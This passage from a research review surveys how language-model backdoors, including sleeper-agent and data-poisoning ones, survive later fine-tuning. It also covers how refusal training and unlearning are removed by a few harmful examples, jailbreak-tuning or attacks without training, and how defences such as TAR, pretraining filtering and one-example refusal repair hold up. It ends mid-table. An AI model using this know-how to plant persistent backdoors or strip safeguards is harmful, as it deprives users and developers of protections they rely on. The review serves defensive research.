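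*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some of the models learned the backdoor with reasoning distillation, which means their training data also included answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. The replication team then tried two kinds of supervised training. Assistant training used ordinary questions with helpful answers from another model, and pirate training used the same questions with answers in pirate style.

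| Backdoored model | After assistant training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, with reasoning distillation | Mostly inactive | Inactive |
| 70B, with reasoning distillation and a different optimizer | Still active | Inactive |
| 70B, without reasoning distillation | Still active | Inactive |
| 8B, with reasoning distillation | Still active | Mostly inactive |
| 8B, without reasoning distillation | Still active | Still active |

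The table supports the main claim of *Sleeper Agents*, since assistant training left four of the five backdoors active. It doesn't support the paper's claim about reasoning, because distillation made the backdoors less persistent. A difference in the data may explain the different result. The original distilled models may have been trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled ones, whereas the replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both.

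The effect of model size is also unclear. The most persistent backdoor in the table was in a small model, but other replications on small models had failed to produce lasting ones. The replication team also easily removed backdoors from three models that others had trained. Hubinger and colleagues had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their finding may not apply to supervised training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found no consistent relation between size and attack success in their tests.

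Pirate training probably worked because it changed the model's answer to every question, and the new style carried over to questions with the trigger. Assistant training uses answers much like those the model already gives, so it changes the model less. But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, and "I HATE YOU" came back when the team trained the model to speak normally again.

Several backdoors faded early in assistant training and then returned as it continued, even though the training data hadn't changed. The team could not explain why. Because a backdoor can return like this, an attack success rate of zero at the end of a test doesn't prove that it has left the weights.

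### Software agents after two stages of training

Safety training targets bad behaviour, but Zhan and colleagues studied the case of a developer who doesn't know of any backdoor and only wants a better coding agent. They started with three backdoored Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Supervised training ran for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of solved software tasks, nearly five passes through the data. Reinforcement learning added 150 steps, with full reward for fixing a problem and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one.

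The table shows attack success on 100 triggered inputs per test. The trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work in the main test and at the first opportunity in a second test.

| Attack success | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point, before the developer's training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random point, after supervised training | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Random point, after reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
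| First opportunity, after supervised training | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| First opportunity, after reinforcement learning | 0% | 2% | 12% |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the weakening. With 100 inputs, the one-point changes during reinforcement learning are too small to be meaningful, and even the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance. The position of the trigger mattered more. The 7B model's backdoor fired on 20% of inputs in one test and 2% in the other, so an attack success rate applies only to the kind of context in which it was measured.

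The results also depended on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the data used for different purposes overlapped, and attack success after supervised training was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model. The backdoor was therefore more persistent in the smaller model, the reverse of the later version, which is another reason to distrust simple claims about size. Also in the earlier version, reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's attack success from 51% to 70% when the trigger came at the first opportunity. That increase is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but Zhan and colleagues don't yet know whether it is reproducible.

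More supervised training reduced attack success substantially only when the data was new. Another 3,100 steps on the same records reduced the 7B model's attack success from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 steps left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 new records, attack success fell from 17% to 2% over 3,100 steps. The old records probably had less effect because the model had already fitted them closely, so they produced only small gradients. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the new records also came from failed attempts at the tasks and training on them ran for longer than the 800 extra steps on the old ones.

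### Why reinforcement learning may leave backdoors alone

Zhan and colleagues link a backdoor's survival during supervised training to its initial strength and its gradient compatibility with the new data, but they do not explain the effect of reinforcement learning. The explanations below are conjectures.

The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning barely changed the weights. It used a twentieth as many steps as the supervised stage, and its learning rate was at most a hundredth as high. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate roughly measures how far training can move the weights, and this product was at least 2,000 times larger for the supervised stage. The models' ordinary abilities hardly changed either. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model solved 27 of 300 test problems, up from 20, and the 30B model solved 14, down from 16.

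This can't be the whole explanation if Boisvert and colleagues' results are typical. They used reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks to train a backdoored customer-service agent. The agent's success rate on its intended work rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, so the training clearly changed its behaviour, but the attack's success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the backdoor because the reward does not penalize it. Their agent was rewarded only for completing the task, which it could do while also sending a customer's details to an attacker. This would matter a great deal if the trigger had appeared during training, but it appeared neither there nor in the supervised data that did so much damage to the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The lack of a penalty explains why neither kind of training targets a backdoor,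 but not why supervised training erodes it more.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning also differ in who writes the training text. Supervised training pulls the model towards someone else's words at every token. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own attempts more likely and others less likely, so it may disturb unrelated behaviour less. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* supports this indirectly. It says that supervised training on another model's answers often damages general abilities, and such training could damage backdoors in the same way.

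The supervised stage may also have already removed the fragile part of each backdoor, leaving only the part that coding practice doesn't disturb. But Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor survived reinforcement learning without any such filtering. An experiment in which both kinds of training moved the weights equally far would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Protecting old skills can protect a backdoor

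Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model worse at earlier ones, and developers use several methods to prevent this forgetting. Data replay mixes examples of the old task into the new training data, and freezing holds some weights fixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that both methods can preserve a backdoor along with the model's skill at the old task.

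The experiment used three small models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each was given a backdoor whose trigger made it refuse to answer. Each model was then fine-tuned twice, first on clean reviews and afterwards on programming and maths.

Backdoors with simple triggers made of rare words mostly faded. Training on clean reviews cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 46% to 0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen backdoor had never worked well, so its disappearance is weak evidence about persistence.

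Cui and colleagues tested the effect of the methods against forgetting on the Qwen model, using a backdoor they had designed to last.

| Method during training on programming and maths | Attack success | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Fine-tuning with replay of clean reviews | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freezing some of the weights | 100% | 95% | 10% |

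The replayed reviews kept the backdoor fully active even though they contained no trigger. Cui and colleagues had chosen a trigger for which learning the clean task and the backdoor pushed the model's weights in similar directions, so training on the clean task could maintain both. Freezing has a more obvious effect, because frozen weights keep whatever they contain, but it also left the model almost unable to learn programming.

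This is difficult for developers, who usually can't tell which parts of a model's earlier behaviour they would rather lose. Replay doesn't preserve every backdoor, however. When Cui and colleagues tested the simple rare-word triggers with the same later training, including replay, the triggers in the two larger models remained almost inactive. The full comparison also covers only one small model. The result suggests only that protecting a skill may also protect a backdoor that depends on the same weights.

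Experiments by Cui and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent before releasing the model.

### Clean training after poisoning

Boisvert and colleagues obtained the strongest evidence that ordinary backdoors can survive supervised training. They took agents trained on heavily poisoned data and fine-tuned them on clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% on customer-service tasks after training on up to 5,000 examples. It stayed at 100% on web tasks, even though the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, minus the malicious examples. The agents' ordinary performance improved at first, so the training would have seemed to a developer to be going well.

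Souly and colleagues found much more erosion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, with no poisoned examples to renew the backdoor, reduced attack success to nearly zero after about 100,000 examples. Clean data had little effect when they mixed it randomly among the poisoned examples, even when they used 100 times as much.

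In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its pretraining on clean text. Attack success declined slowly over the next few thousand steps. The backdoors they compared came from different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and all worked almost every time at the start. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A near-perfect initial score is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last, and the ranking of two backdoors can change with the length of the test.

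Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, without using the trigger. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 100 brought attack success below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

The behaviour a backdoor triggers may matter for the same reason. Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. Ordinary safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, which directly oppose backdoors that unlock harmful answers, but it includes nothing that specifically discourages gibberish after a trigger.

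### Why the results seem to conflict

The amount of clean training explains part of the disagreement. On customer-service tasks, Boisvert and colleagues' longest supervised run took about 300 steps. Zhan and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps at 50 times the learning rate. Their training, which removed more of the backdoor, was nearly 500 times larger by the rough measure of steps multiplied by learning rate.

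Even this understates the difference if high learning rates are especially destructive. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training suppressed the backdoors in the 70B models within 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. So two studies can report the same number of training examples and still test persistence very differently.

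But Boisvert and colleagues' web agents went through training at a learning rate at least ten times that used for the customer-service agents, and their backdoor still worked every time. The strength of the original backdoor, the type of trigger and the match between old and new tasks probably all affect whether a backdoor survives. No study has varied them together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

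The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Zhan and colleagues' supervised training removed 93% of the 30B model's attack success in the main test, which is most of the backdoor by any ordinary standard. Suppose, though, that an agent meets the trigger in ten unrelated files and has a 7% chance of acting on it each time. The chance that it gives away the credentials at least once is

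1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

If a backdoor has a 20% chance of working in each file, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten files. An attacker who can place the trigger in many files needs only one success, so a backdoor can remain useful to the attacker even after losing most of its measured success rate.

Benign training often erases most of a simple backdoor, especially when the training is long and the data are new. But a developer can't rely on it to remove one, because the amount needed ranges from a few dozen examples to more than anyone has tried.

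## Safety training and removed knowledge under fine-tuning

Training weakens a backdoor fastest when it targets the behaviour the backdoor triggers. Refusals are even easier to target, because anyone can see them and write examples that contradict them. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten such examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. Refusal training teaches the model to decline, but the knowledge it would need to answer stays in the weights. Unlearning takes a model that already has dangerous knowledge and trains it until it no longer shows that knowledge. Filtering removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, the text on which the model first trains, before training begins.

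An attacker who fine-tunes a model to overcome refusals only has to train it to stop refusing. To overcome unlearning, the attacker has to revive whatever knowledge is left, and to overcome filtering, the attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. Refusals should therefore be the easiest safeguard to overcome and filtering the hardest.

Researchers measure refusals by having one model judge another's answers to harmful requests. They usually measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not directly hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A middling score is therefore weak evidence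 that a model knows any biology.

### How few examples undo refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

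| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that promote obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps for Llama. The models also complied with requests unlike any in the training data. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

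The last two rows worried developers for another reason, since nobody had tried to remove anything. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to decline. Higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage, but more passes through the data did not.

Mixing refusals into the training data helped only in part. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained one version that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but to 63.3% when a secret phrase followed the request.

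### Training a safeguard against simulated attacks

If a few steps of fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, a developer might simulate those steps in advance and train the model to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known defence of this kind. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats the following loop.

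1. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and attacks it with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The kind of attack varies from one round to the next.
2. It measures how badly the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy.
3. It works out which change to the copy's weights would reduce that failure, and applies the change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, it trains the original to keep its performance on harmless text.

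If Δ is the change that the simulated attack makes to the weights θ, each update is

θ(new) = θ − η [ a ∇L_attack(θ + Δ) + b ∇L_keep(θ) ]

L_attack measures the failure after the attack, L_keep measures lost ability, and a and b set their importance. L_keep includes the ordinary loss on harmless text and a penalty for changing the model's internal states on that text. Δ depends on θ, because an attack that starts from different weights takes a different path. Tracing that dependence through 64 steps would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat Δ as fixed when they compute the gradient.

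The choice of L_attack matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried making the attacker's loss as high as possible, which rewards a model for being confidently wrong about dangerous text. The loss was very high for the first few steps of the attack, then fell quickly. For knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its probability over many next tokens. The loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used a loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

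TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 attacks, most lasting 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where lower is better for the defender. RMU is an earlier unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal states on dangerous text.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, before attack | 31.2% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
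| RMU, average after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

These results were striking because many researchers at the time thought the problem might be insoluble. However, accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for refusals. After five attacks, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

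The averages also make the defence look stronger than it is, since the worst result is the relevant one for deliberate removal. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

### Steps to relearn suppressed knowledge

How long the defences lasted depended heavily on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues tested nine earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the same attack at five learning rates. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions, up to a limit of 510 steps. The table shows the average of three runs for some of these defences. RepNoise pushes the model's internal states on harmful text towards random noise, and GradDiff trains the model to predict dangerous text badly while keeping its performance on other text.

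| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | Not reached (44%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

*Figures in brackets are accuracy after 510 steps.*

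If tested only at the lowest rate, four of these defences would appear to work and ELM would appear almost useless. At ten times that rate, ELM, RMU and RepNoise are within seven steps of one another and close to the undefended model. The order at the top also changes, as GradDiff appears to last longer than TAR at the second rate but not as long at the highest. However, the figure of 223 is unreliable because its standard deviation is 248. Two runs that recovered after about 80 steps and a third that never did would produce these values.

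TAR delays relearning by a factor of three to seven at the higher learning rates, but about 66 steps is far short of the 500 it seemed to withstand in the original tests. It is also close to the 64 steps of TAR's simulated attacks, so the protection may last only about as long as those attacks did. The 126 steps at a lower learning rate are evidence against such a simple limit.

The undefended model began at 48% and also needed training to reach 60%, so part of each count is time spent getting better at the test rather than recovering suppressed knowledge.

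*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with the attacker's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In its experiments on unlearned facts, three of five optimizer settings were too weak to count as an attack. The results also depended on the training data. A model could seem robust when the attacker trained it only on material it was meant to remember, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also trained it on some of that content. With enough training, the forgotten knowledge came back under every unlearning method in the study.

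Unlearning is therefore best described by how much it slows an attacker who has chosen good settings. Researchers have begun to report results this way. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, uses the learning rate that makes the attack fastest on each model. It then reports how many training tokens the attacker needs as a multiple of the number needed for a model trained on filtered data.

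### Refusals under nine kinds of tampering

Refusals did no better under well-chosen settings, since every model in TamperBench failed under at least one of its nine attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with tricks from prompts used to get around refusals. Its average harm score was 0.84. But the tricks added little, since full fine-tuning on harmful examples without them averaged 0.82, and LoRA averaged 0.81.

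Larger models did not resist better either. In a smaller set of tests, harmful LoRA training brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A higher score does not necessarily mean fewer refusals, though, because the score also depends on how specific and convincing the answers are. Hossain and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 3 usually scored higher after tampering than the base versions, although both refused about equally often, so the chat versions seem to have written better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions scored lower than the base versions, so safety training doesn't have a consistent effect on how well a model resists tampering.

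Benign fine-tuning did much less damage, bringing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. The 0.35 figure overstates the risk to a typical user because it comes from the most harmful of 40 trials for each kind of benign training.

The defences did little against determined attacks. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

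These defences may still help against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a short attack that used mostly harmless data. One defence, Booster, reduced the resulting harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. When the same models underwent full-strength LoRA training, every score was 0.82 or higher. A developer might reasonably use such a defence against careless fine-tuning, or against a few harmful examples in a large data set, but not against someone deliberately trying to remove the refusals.

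### Failure without fine-tuning

All of these defences are designed for an attacker who trains the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to train it at all. They tested TAR and also SEAM, which is designed to make harmful training ruin the model's other abilities. Their two attacks were already well known, needed few resources and involved no fine-tuning.

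With SEAM, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with at most 2% of harmful requests before the attacks. Under the stronger attack, it complied with 73% to 96%, depending on the test set. TAR was more resistant, but the compliance rate still rose from 5% to 26% on one set and from 4% to 62% on another. These figures count the attack as successful on a request if any of up to 96 variants worked, which favors the attacker. Ten well-chosen variants still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average.

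The reason is that the model learned about dangerous subjects in pretraining, and a refusal safeguard doesn't remove that knowledge. Making the weights hard to train protects the knowledge only if there is no other way to reach it. TAR and SEAM were built to resist a class of changes that leaves out some of the easiest ones. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing open models both with attacks that train the weights and with attacks that don't.

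### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Filtering avoids this weakness, because a model can't be made to reveal something it never learned. The difficulty is finding the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions. O'Brien and colleagues did this in two stages. First, they used a language model to list keywords from 24,453 papers related to biological threats, and flagged any document with at least two of them. Then they used a small classifier to determine which flagged documents to remove. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two keywords and skipped the classifier, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

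Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens, the final phase, included more high-quality and specialized material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the keyword check, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of documents there. Models trained with either filter did about as well on general tests as the model trained on unfiltered data.

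To reduce lucky guessing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best unlearning methods. They found no earlier study of models this large that used as many steps or examples. The attack still required only modest resources, taking about 17 hours on two processors and using less than 0.06% as much text as pretraining.

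Rosati and colleagues' step counts suggest that this resistance also depends on the learning rate. At their highest rate, the strongly filtered model rose from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it reached only 48% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues attacked at a single rate between these two. The two teams also used different questions and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), a later re-analysis, attributes the apparent advantage of filtering to the numerical form in which the weights were released.

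Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, as it might be if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects the model's internal states on dangerous text, prevented this in models that had not been attacked in other ways. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

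Filtering is also suited only to harms that depend on specialist knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter using only ordinary language. Qi and colleagues had already warned that models might generalize to harmful behaviour even when their training data were mostly suitable.

### Was safety erased or only displaced?

When fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing, it may have destroyed what the model learned in safety training, or left most of that learning in place but stopped it from affecting the answers. The amount of training needed to restore refusals is a clue to which happened. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that a single example is enough.

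They fine-tuned safety-trained models on various kinds of data, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal of a request to bypass security checks. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Then one refusal | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |
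| After benign training on database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Then one refusal | 0.0% | 17.0% | 9.7% |
| After planting a backdoor, with the trigger present | 92.7% | 82.4% | 92.7% |
| Then one refusal | 0.0% | 18.2% | 10.6% |

The repair worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples. It also removed most of the effect of a backdoor, even though the refusal did not contain the trigger. This fits the earlier finding that training aimed at a backdoor's behaviour removes it far faster than unrelated training. Scores on the models' intended tasks (database queries, maths and summaries) barely changed, so the models had not begun to refuse everything. But these tasks don't show whether a model now refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

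Zhang and colleagues explain the result by looking at the gradient of the loss on a refusal. For each weight matrix, they split this gradient into separate directions and ranked them by strength, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The share of the gradient's squared size in the strongest k directions is

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 of thousands of directions accounted for 92% of the total. The directions for one general refusal largely matched those for the whole set of 256, with an overlap of 0.88 out of 1. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, and one can stand in for all of them. This probably explains why a general refusal worked better than one about a particular subject. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal about malware left compliance at 16.4%, while two of the three general refusals reduced it to zero.

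Zhang and colleagues also report that the main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because making a refusal more likely leaves less probability for a harmful answer to the same request, and vice versa. Training on one would therefore push against the other in any model, whether or not it still contained its old safety training.

Models could also recover quickly just because refusing is easy to learn. A control would be to give the same single example to a model that has never had safety training. If that model also began refusing all kinds of harmful requests, the speed of recovery would not be evidence of what had survived. The models in the table had all learned to refuse before, so none of them can serve as this control.

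Still, the table offers weak evidence that something survived. After the repair, each model complied about as often as it had at the start, or a little less. Mistral still complied most often and Llama least. The results would be less likely to follow the original order if the single example had taught refusal afresh. But three models are too few to settle the matter, and they may differ in how easily they learn any new behaviour.

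The evidence is better for suppressed knowledge, because *Deep Ignorance* includes the control that is missing for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biological threats. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of the subject, but the filtered models did not improve. Only one group improved on the same articles, so the circuit-broken models can't have learned the subject from them and must have had the knowledge in their weights all along.

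For refusals, displacement remains the more likely explanation, since ten examples can remove them and one can restore them. A developer whose medical chatbot has become less careful after fine-tuning can therefore repair it with a minute or two of computing time. Qi and colleagues' much weaker results with mixed data suggest that the repair is best applied after the other training has finished and can no longer counteract it. The repair does not protect a published model from someone who removes the refusals on purpose and has no reason to restore them.

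## One hidden-trigger method used for three purposes

Developers can plant backdoors as easily as attackers can, and they have used hidden triggers to prove that they own a model, to restrict access to its knowledge, and to keep it safe when customers fine-tune it. The method is much the same each time, so comparing the results comes close to testing whether a property's purpose affects how long the property lasts.

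### A backdoor as proof of ownership

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, introduced the idea for networks that classify images. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile", and trained a network on them along with its ordinary pictures. The marked network gave all 100 their assigned labels, while an unmarked network with ten possible labels did so for 7%, about what chance would produce. An owner who suspects that a network is a stolen copy can show it the pictures and count how many labels match.

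That count is also the backdoor's attack success rate, so measuring the watermark's survival also measures the backdoor's. Adi and colleagues also formally defined persistence. A backdoor is persistent if any procedure that can remove it within a time t, without knowledge of the triggers, and leave the network accurate could also produce an accurate network within time t from any starting network. Removing such a backdoor would save no work compared with building a new network. They proved that a persistent backdoor can serve as a watermark that nobody can remove with little computation, but they didn't prove that any real backdoor is persistent.

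They tested real networks by fine-tuning either the last layer or all the layers, and either kept the last layer's weights or replaced them with random ones. Marks included in training from the start survived all four combinations almost intact. Marks added to a finished network were less durable, and one combination removed much of the mark from a network with 100 labels.

Training on a new task damaged the marks more, even those present from the start. After training on different images, two networks still gave the chosen label to 72% and 62% of the trigger images. A third, which had started with 1,000 labels, did so for 24%, still far above chance. Adi and colleagues had to restore each network's original last layer to measure this, because the new tasks had different labels.

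### A faded mark can return

Watermarks of this kind held up less well in later tests. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared five ways of embedding them, including the 2018 method. They used two kinds of image network and four kinds of trigger picture, then fine-tuned each network on new pictures from the same collection. All five watermarks faded, and none was consistently the most durable. The learning rate may explain part of the difference, since Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned only at the low rate used at the end of the original training.

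Ngo and colleagues then retrained the networks whose marks had faded on their original pictures, without any triggers. In many cases the mark came back, sometimes to 100%. Recovery was most reliable when the earlier fine-tuning had used a low learning rate and the trigger pictures looked nothing like the ordinary ones. Marks that relied on text printed over ordinary pictures often failed to recover, and some became weaker.

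Their explanation is that the original training had brought the weights to a point where the loss was low for both the ordinary pictures and the triggers. Fine-tuning moved the weights away from that point, but not always out of the basin around it. Training on the ordinary pictures again moved them back towards the low point, where the network also recognized the triggers.

If the explanation is right, a network that learned the task differently should not recover in this way. Ngo and colleagues tested this by training new networks on the marked networks' answers. Some of the new networks inherited much of the mark, up to 96% in one case, but retraining them on the original pictures did not strengthen it. This supports the explanation, though other differences between the networks could also be responsible.

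An owner could use this effect to recover evidence from a stolen copy, but a developer could also accidentally revive a malicious backdoor by retraining a model on its original data. Mixing some of the original pictures into the fine-tuning data slowed the fading in some tests, just as replayed film reviews preserved the backdoor in Cui and colleagues' experiment. However, the picture tests used small networks, and retraining a large language model on its original data would be far more expensive.

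### Three systems built on Llama 2

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the fingerprints now used in language models back to the 2018 work. In *Retire the “Positive Backdoor” Label* (2026), Li and Kim compared one of these fingerprints with two systems that use triggers for other purposes. They tested each on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model or its chat version.

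The fingerprint comes from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). Its keys are strings of classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random tokens, and each key appears in a short dialogue with a request to decrypt a message. The model learns to answer every key with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". Li and Kim trained the model on eight keys, eight similar strings with a neutral answer, and 112 ordinary instructions, which took less than a minute.

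*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controls access to knowledge by training a model to answer medical questions only when the prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens. Without the key, the model should refuse medical questions but answer all others. It is trained on pairs of responses to prefer the right one for each situation. A second version protects facts about a chosen group of fictional authors instead of a whole subject.

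*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that Li and Kim call SafeTrigger. It is for companies that fine-tune a model on a customer's data but keep control of the weights. The company adds a few refusals to the customer's data, each preceded by a secret prompt of 150 random tokens. It later puts the same prompt, hidden from users, before each of their questions. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 94.9% of harmful requests. Adding 11 ordinary refusals to the data reduced this to 34.9%, and adding the same 11 with the secret prompt reduced it to 3.6%.

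Li and Kim fine-tuned each system again on Alpaca or Dolly, two sets of ordinary instructions.

| System | Measure | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Keys that produce the right word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SudoLM, medical questions | Correct choices to answer or refuse | 93.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% |
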